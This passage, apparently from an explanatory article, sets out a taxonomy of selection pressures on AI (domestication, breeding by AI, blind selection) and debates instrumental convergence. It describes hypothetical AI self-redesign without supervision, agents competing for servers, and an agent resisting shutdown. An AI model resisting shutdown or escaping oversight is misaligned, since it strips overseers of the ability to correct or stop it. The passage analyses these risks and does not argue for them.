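| Who creates new variants | Who decides which ones run | Example | Kind of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | A company chooses between two versions of a model | Domestication |
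| AI | People | The programs in Harris's model | Domestication |
| AI | The same AI | A system redesigns itself without supervision | Breeding by AI |
| AI or copying errors | Nobody | Self-copying agents compete for servers | Blind selection |

The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs in the second row, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents produce offspring. Automating more AI research would move developers away from domestication only if they also let AI set the tests or decide what to run.

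Breeding by AI could be dangerous even if it weren't blind, because the AI might breed for aims that people don't share. If there were many such systems, selection could also become blind, because each might plan its own successors carefully without anyone planning which lineages gained the most computing power. Similarly, managers plan what their own firms do, but nobody plans which firms will survive. Competition between lineages could therefore still favour the ones that took the most resources, even if each lineage planned ahead.

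### Self-serving behaviour without evolution

AI could also behave selfishly without descending from anything selfish, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises this argument, known as instrumental convergence, as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this argument out of their paper.

Boudry elsewhere calls the argument weak and speculative. He thinks people confuse the lasting, self-interested drives of animals with the narrow targets that programmers give machines. Drexler accepts the argument, but only for systems that act to achieve final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake, and not for every system that can reason about goals. A model may be able to explain why a robot should avoid being switched off without trying to avoid being switched off itself.

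Under Drexler's condition, it matters what kind of goal-directedness customers reward. An agent with a three-day job may have a reason to avoid being switched off during those three days, because it couldn't finish the job. Developers who want it to persist through other obstacles can still train it to accept interruption. If that training fails, the agent might resist shutdown even though none of its ancestors gained copies by resisting. A ban on self-copying agents would not prevent this, because an agent can resist being switched off without copying itself.
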